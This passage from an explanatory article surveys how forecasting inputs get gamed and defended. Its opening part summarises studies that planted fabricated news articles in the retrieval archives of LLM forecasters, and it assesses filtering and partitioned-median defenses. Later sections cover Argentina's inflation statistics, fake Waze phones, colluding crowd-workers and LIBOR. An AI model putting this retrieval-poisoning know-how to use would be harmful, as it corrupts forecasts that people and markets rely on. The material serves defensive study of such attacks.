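On days with no attack, the filter changed 27 percent of decisions. Running the unprotected system a second time changed 18 percent, so the filter accounts for about nine points. Accuracy didn't measurably fall, but on share questions it was already near 50 percent and had little room to fall. The forecaster also became less confident. Only 37 percent of its previously confident forecasts stayed confident and on the same side.

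The filter removed only 35 percent of genuine articles in which someone had changed one fact. These articles reversed 32 percent of opposing forecasts with or without the filter. That is less than half the effect of an invented event, so the filter does limit what an attacker can achieve.

Partitioned retrieval is designed for cases where some false articles get through. The system splits its archive into, say, eight parts, makes one forecast from each, and reports the median. Each article is in only one part, so it can corrupt only one of the eight forecasts. This cut reversals from 82 to 14 percent.

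The median protects the forecast only while corrupted forecasts are a minority, and an attacker can corrupt more of them by publishing more articles. In Zhang and Stadie's test, four articles about the same event raised reversals from 15 to 38 percent. Lu and Zhang tried a similar defense, with one forecast for each article and one made without any. It worked against a single fabrication and made the forecaster more accurate on ordinary days, but five fabrications among about seven forecasts still flipped the result in 52 percent of cases.

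Partitioning also has drawbacks on days without fabricated news. It changed 21 percent of decisions, compared with 9 percent for a re-run, and it cut the response to genuine fresh news by about a third. A real scoop starts out as one article in one part of the archive, so taking the median filters it out just as it would a fake.

The two defenses fail in different ways, so Zhang and Stadie combined them by filtering the passages inside each part. The table shows the share of opposing forecasts that reversed. With no article, 9 percent reversed on a re-run.

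| Articles the attacker added | Partitioning alone | Partitioning and filtering |
|---|---|---|
| 1 invented | 15% | 11% |
| 4 invented, from different angles | 38% | 11% |
| 1 genuine with a changed fact | 12% | 6% |
| 4 genuine with a changed fact | 17% | 7% |
| 16 genuine with a changed fact | 26% | 18% |

Zhang and Stadie count the defense as beaten at sixteen articles, under a rule they fixed beforehand. The evidence is thin, because it comes from 42 questions and the gap between 18 and 9 percent is within the margin of error. Still, the trend is to be expected, because the filter lets through about half of the altered articles, leaving the median to limit their effect.

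The combination discarded 39 percent of the genuine passages, raised the share of no-call forecasts from 62 to 76 percent, and needed 48 language model calls per forecast. It also works only for someone who owns the archive. A system that searches the open web can't split the web into eight parts, so it can use only the filter from these two defenses.

### From the archive to the open web

Neither research team published a fabricated article on the live web, which would have put false news where real people could read it. Zhang and Stadie's archives held between 2,867 and 4,521 passages. On the open web, a search engine has to index a new article, which must then outrank far more competitors, so a live system might find it less than 90 percent of the time. The rebuilt systems also lack the companies' search tools, and the companies may run checks they haven't described publicly.

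Lu and Zhang's library was much larger, and their results are some evidence that size alone wouldn't protect a forecaster. Each search covered 60 days of a 16-month library, or roughly two million real articles, and the systems still retrieved the fabricated ones 84 percent of the time. But those systems retrieved 20 articles per question, and few real articles would have matched a question like the one about Tether as closely as the fabricated ones did. Zhang and Stadie's single search kept only five passages, and on share questions it had plenty of real company news to choose from.

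None of these studies reports a case of someone planting a fabricated article to move an AI forecaster in actual use. Such an attack could have gone unnoticed, because the article would look like any other dubious news story and the forecaster's average accuracy might not change. Attackers have a plausible motive, since people run these systems on prediction markets, and an attacker who knew which way a forecaster was about to move could trade ahead of it.

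Neither team tested the newest models, and it isn't clear that those will be harder to fool, because better reasoning doesn't tell a model whether a recent event happened. In Wang and Saxena's test, two false reports of executives in trouble changed GPT-4o's decisions 93 percent of the time and those of GPT-5, a later model that reasons before answering, 43 percent of the time. But a made-up table of market indicators fooled GPT-5 60 percent of the time and never fooled GPT-4o, and overall the two were about equally vulnerable.

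A checker with its own search tool could look for a second report of the event, but Zhang and Stadie didn't test one. Such a checker would probably have caught their fabrications, because they had searched the web to make sure nobody had reported the invented events. It would also need a rule for true stories that only one outlet has published so far.

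## How gamed inputs can be detected and blunted

A forecaster can check a crowdsourced signal against another measurement, make false entries harder to submit, identify trustworthy contributors, or change the formula so that lying brings less benefit. Each method has a known workaround, and most work best on people who don't know about them.

### Weighing a proxy against an anchor

Suppose a forecaster has two estimates of this month's car sales. The search index puts them at 64,000, and last month's official figure suggests 60,000. If the two kinds of error are unrelated, the most accurate combination gives each estimate a weight in inverse proportion to the variance of its error (the average squared miss):

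$$\hat{y} = \frac{\sigma_o^2 \, p + \sigma_p^2 \, o}{\sigma_p^2 + \sigma_o^2}$$

Here $p$ is the estimate from searches, $o$ is the estimate from the official figure, and $\sigma_p^2$ and $\sigma_o^2$ are their error variances. Suppose, in thousands of cars, that $p$ is 64 and $o$ is 60, with typical errors of 4 and 2. The variances are then 16 and 4, so searches get a weight of 4/20, or 0.2, and the combined estimate is 60,800 cars. If false searches caused the whole difference between $p$ and $o$, the combined estimate is only 800 cars too high.

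The official figure becomes a worse guide as it gets older. If its variance grows by 3 each month, the weight on searches rises from 0.2 to 0.30 after another month and 0.38 after two. The same false searches then raise the estimate by 1,200 cars after one month and 1,500 after two, so manipulation has the most effect just before a new official figure comes out.

Once that figure is out, the forecaster can compare it with the estimate from the searches. If the official figure for a past month has a typical error of 1, the gap between the two is typically $\sqrt{16+1}$, or 4.1, in a month without manipulation. An alarm set at twice that gap would go off by chance in about one such month out of twenty, and it would catch a distortion of 4 only about 15 percent of the time.

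Adding up the gaps works better, because honest errors partly cancel out and a steady distortion doesn't. After $n$ months the sum of honest gaps is typically $4.1\sqrt{n}$, while a distortion of 4 has added $4n$. The distortion outgrows twice the typical sum in the fifth month. (Someone who checks the sum every month will get more false alarms than one in twenty, so a real system would need a higher bar and would take longer.)

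This catches drift and steady contamination, which don't react to the alarm, and weekly recalibration like ARGO's for flu can then repair the model. The alarm is much weaker against manipulation. A distortion of 1 would take more than five years to show up in the sum, and someone who pushes the estimate only once, to win a bet, will have the money before the official figure arrives.

### When the anchor is the false one

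A forecaster can't tell from a gap between two series which one is wrong. In January 2007 Argentina's government took control of the national statistics institute, INDEC, and fired the people who computed the consumer price index. To check the official inflation figures that followed, Cavallo (2013), in *Online and official price indexes*, used software to collect prices from supermarket websites in Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Venezuela every day from October 2007 to March 2011. For each country, Cavallo built a price index from one supermarket's prices and compared it with the official index for the same kinds of goods.

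In Chile, annual inflation averaged 3.00 percent in online prices and 3.19 percent in the official figures. In Venezuela, the averages were 27.43 percent online and 29.38 percent officially, and those for Brazil and Colombia also nearly matched. In Argentina, inflation averaged 20.14 percent online and 8.38 percent officially.

Argentina's official index fell behind online prices by an average of 0.84 percentage points a month. In any one month, a gap of that size could easily be noise, since a single supermarket may raise its prices a few weeks before or after others do. But the gaps accumulated, and by March 2011 online prices had more than doubled while the official index had risen by 35 percent.

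Argentina's government said that private inflation estimates used small, unrepresentative samples. The close match in the other four countries is good evidence against this, and Cavallo also tested other explanations. A second, online-only supermarket with richer customers gave similar results, as did the 597 products that were under government price controls at some point. The most telling check used a basket of 45 basic foods. When striking farmers blocked roads and caused food shortages in March 2008, the basket's online price jumped, but its official price hardly changed. Cavallo and Rigobon (2016), in *The Billion Prices Project*, note that some provincial governments and surveys of households' inflation expectations also pointed to rates similar to the online estimates.

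Although Argentina's official inflation figures were too low, their monthly changes followed online prices more closely than official figures did in any of the other countries. Cavallo found that an index built from one third of each day's online inflation looked almost exactly like the official one. Shrinking the final number would be easier than altering thousands of prices, and fewer people would have to know.

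Recalibrating a model against official statistics can correct drift, but if those statistics are false, it teaches the model to reproduce them. A forecaster who fitted online prices to Argentina's official annual inflation would have found a slope of 0.36, and the resulting model would have predicted the false official figures rather well.

The damage also spread to poverty statistics, because INDEC uses the price of the food basket to count the poor. Calculated with online prices, the share of people in extreme poverty in early 2011 was 6.69 percent, compared with the official 2.5 percent.

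In February 2011 the government fined economists heavily and threatened them with jail if they kept publishing their own inflation estimates, but it couldn't stop Cavallo from collecting prices from abroad. According to Cavallo and Rigobon, the manipulation went on until December 2015, after voters had elected a new government.

To get around this, the government would have had to corrupt the supermarkets' prices as well. Its price controls held some prices down for a few weeks at a time, but retailers raised them quickly afterwards. A forecaster therefore needs another measurement that the suspected manipulator can't tamper with. Weather stations around Charles de Gaulle airport provided such a measurement and exposed the false temperature there.

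### Making false participants expensive

Many crowdsourced signals have no good reference data to check them against, or none that arrives in time. The next best defense is to stop one person from posing as many. In 2020 the artist Simon Weckert pulled a handcart of 99 phones through Berlin and made Google Maps show a traffic jam on a nearly empty street. *Defending against Sybil Devices in Crowdsourced Mapping Services* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2015) describes doing the same to the navigation app Waze without any phones.

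Waze estimates traffic from the positions that its users' phones send. Researchers ran the app on simulated phones that reported invented positions on remote roads in the middle of the night, and stopped whenever a real user came near. With nobody else on the road, one simulated car was enough to make Waze show a jam. On a highway with a 65 mph limit, Waze showed a jam whenever the car went slower than about 40 mph.

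On a busy road the false cars have to outweigh the real ones. By varying the number of slow and fast cars, Wang and colleagues worked out how Waze seemed to combine them:

$$S = \frac{n_{1} v_{1} + n_{2} \bar{v}}{n_{1} + n_{2}}$$

Here $n_1$ and $v_1$ are the number and speed of the cars in the larger group, $n_2$ is the number in the smaller group, and $\bar{v}$ is the average speed of all the cars. Each car in the smaller group counts as if it were moving at the average speed.

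Suppose ten real cars are going 65 mph and somebody adds nine false ones at 10 mph. The plain average is 39 mph, which would register as a jam. The formula gives 53, so the road still shows as clear. With eleven false cars, the formula gives 22. It resists a minority of false reports better than an average does, but then fails abruptly, much as a median does at its breakdown point.

Outnumbering real drivers took little computing power. A laptop could run only ten simulated phones, so the researchers intercepted the app's messages to Waze's servers and wrote a short program that sent the same messages. One server could then run 1,000 false cars using 2 percent of its processor, and a script could register 1,000 accounts in a day. The researchers sent 1,000 false cars down an empty Texas highway at 15 mph, looping them back every 15 minutes. A jam appeared on Waze after five minutes and stayed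 for the whole hour of the test. False jams didn't carry over to Google Maps, but false accident reports did.

The proposed defence relies on the fact that a ghost can't be physically near anything. Waze would occasionally ask one phone to broadcast a random string as the name of a Wi-Fi network, and ask a nearby phone to report the name it sees. In tests between two cars at about 65 mph, this worked 98 percent of the time within 80 meters and less than 10 percent of the time beyond 140 meters. Each success adds a link between the two phones, and over months the links form a network of phones that have met.

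Ghosts can claim to have met each other, but they connect to the real network only through phones that the attacker actually drives around. So Waze can find them by starting from a few places it trusts, such as the Wi-Fi in known cafés, and spreading trust outwards:

1. Each trusted place starts with an equal amount of trust.
2. Everyone passes their trust on to the phones they have met, in proportion to the number of meetings.
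3. After a few rounds, Waze stops and divides each phone's trust by its number of meetings.
4. The phones with the lowest scores are probably ghosts.

If a driver's phone has had 50 meetings, one of them with the attacker, the attacker gets a fiftieth of that driver's trust, which all the attacker's ghost devices must share.

Wang and colleagues tested this ranking only in a simulation, with 10,000 real users and 1,000 ghosts. When all the ghosts were behind one real phone, a random ghost ranked below a random user more than 98 percent of the time, even after that phone had met real users 50,000 times. The attacker needed at least 500 real phones, one for every two ghosts, to make the ranking no better than a coin toss. At 50 dollars for a used phone, that would cost at least 25,000 dollars, and the attacker would also have to do a lot of driving.

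The check also affects real drivers. To measure errors, the researchers treated the bottom 10 percent of the ranking, or 1,100 accounts, as ghosts. At least 100 of those accounts belonged to real people, even if the ranking was perfect. A phone that is new, or that rarely passes another Waze user, would probably be among the first removed.

This method detects manipulation and contamination by software, but not drift. It wouldn't have caught Weckert, because his phones were real and could have met as many others as he liked. The network of shared reviewers on Amazon works the opposite way, because cheating sellers are exposed by links they can't avoid making.

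Many apps don't check for absurd entries. Khan, Woszczyk and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing Improper Input Validation Vulnerabilities of Mobile Crowdsourcing Services*, sent false data to ten popular apps, and eight accepted it. The accepted entries included a run equal to 2,007 trips around the Earth and false reports of gunshots. They estimate that simple plausibility checks would cut the room for such entries by up to 99.58 percent. These checks are well worth adding, but someone who wants to move an estimate has no reason to send an absurd value when a plausible false one, such as a car speed of 15 mph, would pass them.

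### Working out who is reliable

If many people answer the same questions, a forecaster can judge each person's reliability by how often they agree with the others. The standard method, published by Dawid and Skene in 1979, estimates the true answers and each person's reliability together, with neither given in advance.

Miao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Attack under Disguise*, describe the version for yes-or-no questions. Let $\alpha_k$ be the chance that person $k$ says yes when the truth is yes, $\beta_k$ the chance that they say no when the truth is no, and $p$ the share of questions whose true answer is yes. Write $x_k = 1$ if person $k$ said yes and 0 if they said no. The probability that the true answer is yes is then

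$$\omega = \frac{p \prod_k \alpha_k^{x_k}(1-\alpha_k)^{1-x_k}}{p \prod_k \alpha_k^{x_k}(1-\alpha_k)^{1-x_k} + (1-p)\prod_k \beta_k^{1-x_k}(1-\beta_k)^{x_k}}$$

Suppose two people who are right 90 percent of the time say that a road is jammed, and three who are right 60 percent of the time say that it isn't. If $p$ is one half, the numerator is proportional to 0.9² × 0.4³ = 0.0518 and the other term in the denominator to 0.1² × 0.6³ = 0.0022. The probability of a jam is therefore 96 percent, although the majority said there was none.

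The method then uses these probabilities to re-estimate each person's accuracy. It sets $\alpha_k$ to the share of the probable yes questions on which person $k$ said yes, and $\beta_k$ to the share of the probable no questions on which they said no. It repeats the two steps until the estimates stop changing.

Weighting answers by each person's estimated reliability handles contamination well. Someone who clicks at random gets a reliability of about 50 percent, and their answers stop counting. Even a consistent liar's answers are useful. If their reliability is 10 percent, a "no" from them raises the probability of "yes" from 50 to 90 percent.

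Colluders can do better by telling the truth most of the time. Miao and colleagues wrote a program that chooses the colluders' answers. On questions where the honest answers are nearly unanimous, the colluders agree with everybody else and earn a good score. They then use that score to sway questions where the honest answers are close to a tie.

A test of the clever attack used real data in which 64 people had judged whether smiles in 2,134 photographs were genuine, with about eight answers per photograph. Two colluders who gave 250 answers each changed the result for more than 10 percent of the photographs. When colluders made up 27 percent of the participants, they changed nearly half of the results. Colluders who instead always contradicted the estimated truth achieved very little. On a set of tweets with 20 answers each, however, the clever attack changed no more than about 2 percent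 of the results.

The program knew everyone else's answers, which few real attackers would know, and it counted any changed result as a success. Tahmasebian, Xiong and colleagues (2020) point out in *Crowdsourcing Under Data Poisoning Attacks* that some changes must have corrected mistakes, so they measured accuracy against the known truth instead.

In a comparison of eight ways of combining answers, Dawid and Skene's method was among the best against people who lied on every question, until liars made up 40 to 50 percent of the participants and its accuracy fell to zero. By then the liars agreed with each other more than the honest people did, so the method rated the liars as more reliable.

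The ranking changed when attackers lied only on the 10 or 20 percent of questions they cared about and answered the rest truthfully. Dawid and Skene's method was now among the worst on the questions under attack. Its overall accuracy rose as more attackers joined, because most of their answers were true, so an operator who watched only that figure would have missed the attack. A neural network that did not assign people explicit reliability scores held up better, as did a form of majority vote that penalizes people who often contradict others.

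Collecting more answers per question helped against nearly every attack, but it also makes the signal more expensive for honest buyers. A forecaster could rate news sites in the same way, to supplement the passage filters that some AI forecasters might use. A fabricator could then earn a good rating by publishing accurate news for a year before publishing a false article.

The method also needs questions with one true answer. It suits "is this road jammed?" but not "do you approve of the president?", where someone who disagrees with the majority may just have a different opinion. If everyone's answers shift together, as they do after a platform changes the wording of a question, the contributors still agree with each other, so the shift goes unnoticed.

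### Designing a benchmark that people want to move

LIBOR, the London Interbank Offered Rate, was a nowcast meant to show the interest rate at which big banks could borrow from one another. Every day, its administrator polled a few banks, dropped the highest and lowest answers and averaged the rest. By one estimate, contracts worth 200 trillion dollars depended on the result.

Duffie and Stein (2015), in *Reforming LIBOR and Other Financial Market Benchmarks*, describe two reasons for lying in the bank poll used to set LIBOR. During the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009, some banks reported rates that were too low because paying a high rate made a bank look weak. Their answers bunched together unrealistically, which helped to expose them. The other reason was profit, as traders who held contracts tied to LIBOR asked the colleagues who answered the poll to shade their answers. One trader at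 Barclays wrote, "Would love to get a high 1m", meaning the one-month rate.

Dropping the highest and lowest reports before averaging limited how much one bank could move LIBOR, but even a small change could make lying profitable. Suppose sixteen banks report rates that are each 0.01 percentage points apart, and the administrator drops the top four and the bottom four. If the eighth-lowest bank instead reports an absurdly low rate, that report is dropped and the fourth-lowest rate is included in the average. LIBOR falls by 0.005 percentage points, which is worth 125,000 dollars on a three-month contract over 10 billion dollars.

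Duffie and Stein each led an official group on reforming benchmarks like LIBOR, and both groups recommended using actual transactions wherever possible. But banks hardly lent to each other any more at the maturities that mattered. Including other kinds of bank borrowing makes the rate harder to manipulate but also changes what it measures. Lenders have since replaced LIBOR.

Transactions can be false too, since a trader can buy at a silly price on purpose. In *Robust Benchmark Design* (2014), Duffie and Dworczak ask how much each transaction should count. In their model, a trader who distorts the price of a trade loses money in proportion to the size of the trade. If trades of size $s$ get weight $f(s)$, and the trader gains $R$ from each unit that the benchmark moves, cheating pays when

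$$R \cdot f(s) > \gamma s$$

where $\gamma$ is the cost of distorting the price by one unit on a trade of size 1. If every trade has the same weight, anyone with something to gain can make a tiny trade at a false price and come out ahead. Small trades must therefore count for little.

One of their examples has ten traders, trade sizes $s$ spread evenly from 0 to 1, a $\gamma$ of 1, and values of $R$ from −5 to 5. Equal weights would give an average squared error of 0.10 if everybody were honest, but everybody with a stake would cheat, raising the error to 0.20. Weights of $s/5$ make cheating unprofitable for everybody, but they waste the information in small honest trades, and the error is 0.167. The most accurate of the simple rules they try allows some cheating. It uses weights of $s/4$ up to a certain size and constant weights after that, so a fifth of the traders cheat, and the error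 is 0.16.

Traders can get around this rule by splitting one large trade into several smaller ones, because two medium trades together count for more than one large trade. Duffie and Dworczak show that if the administrator can't stop this, the best weights are proportional to trade size, which gives the volume-weighted average price that many exchanges already use. In another example, these weights cut the share of traders who cheat from 28 to 7 percent but raise the error from 0.142 to 0.19, because the remaining cheats make the biggest trades and so get the most weight. The published version, *Robust benchmark design* (Duffie and Dworczak, 2021), shows that such weights also resist a certain form of collusion.

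Whether to use a mean or a median depends on the manipulator's costs. Hernando-Veciana (2025), in *Optimal Benchmark Design under Costly Manipulation*, distinguishes a variable cost, which grows with the size of the distortion, from a fixed cost for each price altered. Suppose a benchmark is built from 100 identical prices and a manipulator wants to raise it by 1. Raising the mean takes a total distortion of 100, which can all go into one price. Raising the median can be done by adding 1 to each of 51 prices, a total distortion of 51. In this example, the mean is therefore more costly to manipulate if the cost is proportional to the total distortion, and the median is more costly to manipulate if the cost is a fixed amount per price.

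| What it costs to falsify a price | Cheapest way to move the mean | Cheapest way to move the median |
|---|---|---|
| The square of the distortion | Raise all 100 by 1, for 100 | Raise 51 by 1, for 51 |
| 10 per price, whatever the distortion | Raise one by 100, for 10 | Raise 51 by 1, for 510 |

Hernando-Veciana proves in general that the mean is the better choice when exaggeration is expensive and that the median is better when it is free. When both the cost of exaggerating and the fixed cost of manipulating matter, the best choice, at least if the honest prices are all the same, is a trimmed mean, which drops the most extreme prices. It should drop more of them as the fixed cost becomes more important.

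This explains some of the repairs in other markets. Moving the price of Bitcoin further costs more money, so averaging over the last minute was a sensible rule for Polymarket. Fabricating an article, review or survey answer takes no more effort when its claims are extreme, which favors the median that partitioned retrieval uses.

Hernando-Veciana cites the Mango Markets case, in which a trader spent $10 million to inflate the price that a lending platform used to value collateral. The trader then borrowed more than $116 million against that collateral and didn't repay the loan.

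Benchmark rules can also penalize false reports directly. Coulter, Shapiro and Zimmerman (2017), in *A Mechanism for LIBOR*, propose fining a bank when its transaction differs from a comparison rate. Weighting rules alone make manipulation less profitable, but they don't identify manipulators or address drift.

### Expecting people to game the model

For any model, a forecaster can work out how people will respond to the rule and choose the rule with that response in mind, as Duffie and Dworczak do for benchmarks. Computer scientists call this strategic classification when the model sorts people or accounts into groups.

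Suppose a traffic app counts only phones that have travelled a minimum distance in the past month. If nobody cheated, 10 miles would be enough to exclude phones lying in drawers. But if faking a mile costs 5 cents and getting a fake phone counted is worth 4 dollars, a cheater will fake up to 80 miles per phone. The app's designer can prevent this by setting the minimum just above 80 miles, where faking a phone costs more than it earns.

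The 80-mile minimum also excludes honest drivers. If 12 percent of real drivers travel between 10 and 80 miles a month, the app now ignores 120 of every 1,000 unless they drive further than they need to. These drivers are unlikely to be a random sample, since people who drive little may be older or poorer than the rest, or live where everything is close. The app's estimates would get worse on the streets they use. If the ghosts became twice as valuable, the minimum would have to rise to 160 miles and exclude even more honest drivers.

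As with benchmarks, the designer may do better by setting a lower minimum and accepting some ghosts. Either way, the designer has to know roughly what cheating costs and what it is worth. If the estimate is too low, ghosts get in, and if it is too high, the app excludes honest drivers unnecessarily. This method also works against some contamination, because bots that want payment respond to incentives much as manipulators do. It doesn't help with drift, which doesn't respond to incentives.

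For an estimate like car sales, the equivalent is to give the proxy less weight than unmanipulated data would justify. In the earlier example, cutting the slope from 0.8 to 0.4 reduces the distortion from 4,000 cars to 1,000. But if genuine interest in cars rises by 10 points, the estimate goes up by 4,000 instead of 8,000. This error is largest at turning points, when the proxy is most useful.

When false data is more expensive to produce, a system can exclude fewer honest users. If the traffic app required each phone to come near a real one before its miles counted, and this raised the cost of a false mile from 5 cents to 40, the app could lower its minimum from 80 miles to 10 and count all 120 of those drivers again. Faking enough miles to reach the minimum would still cost $4.
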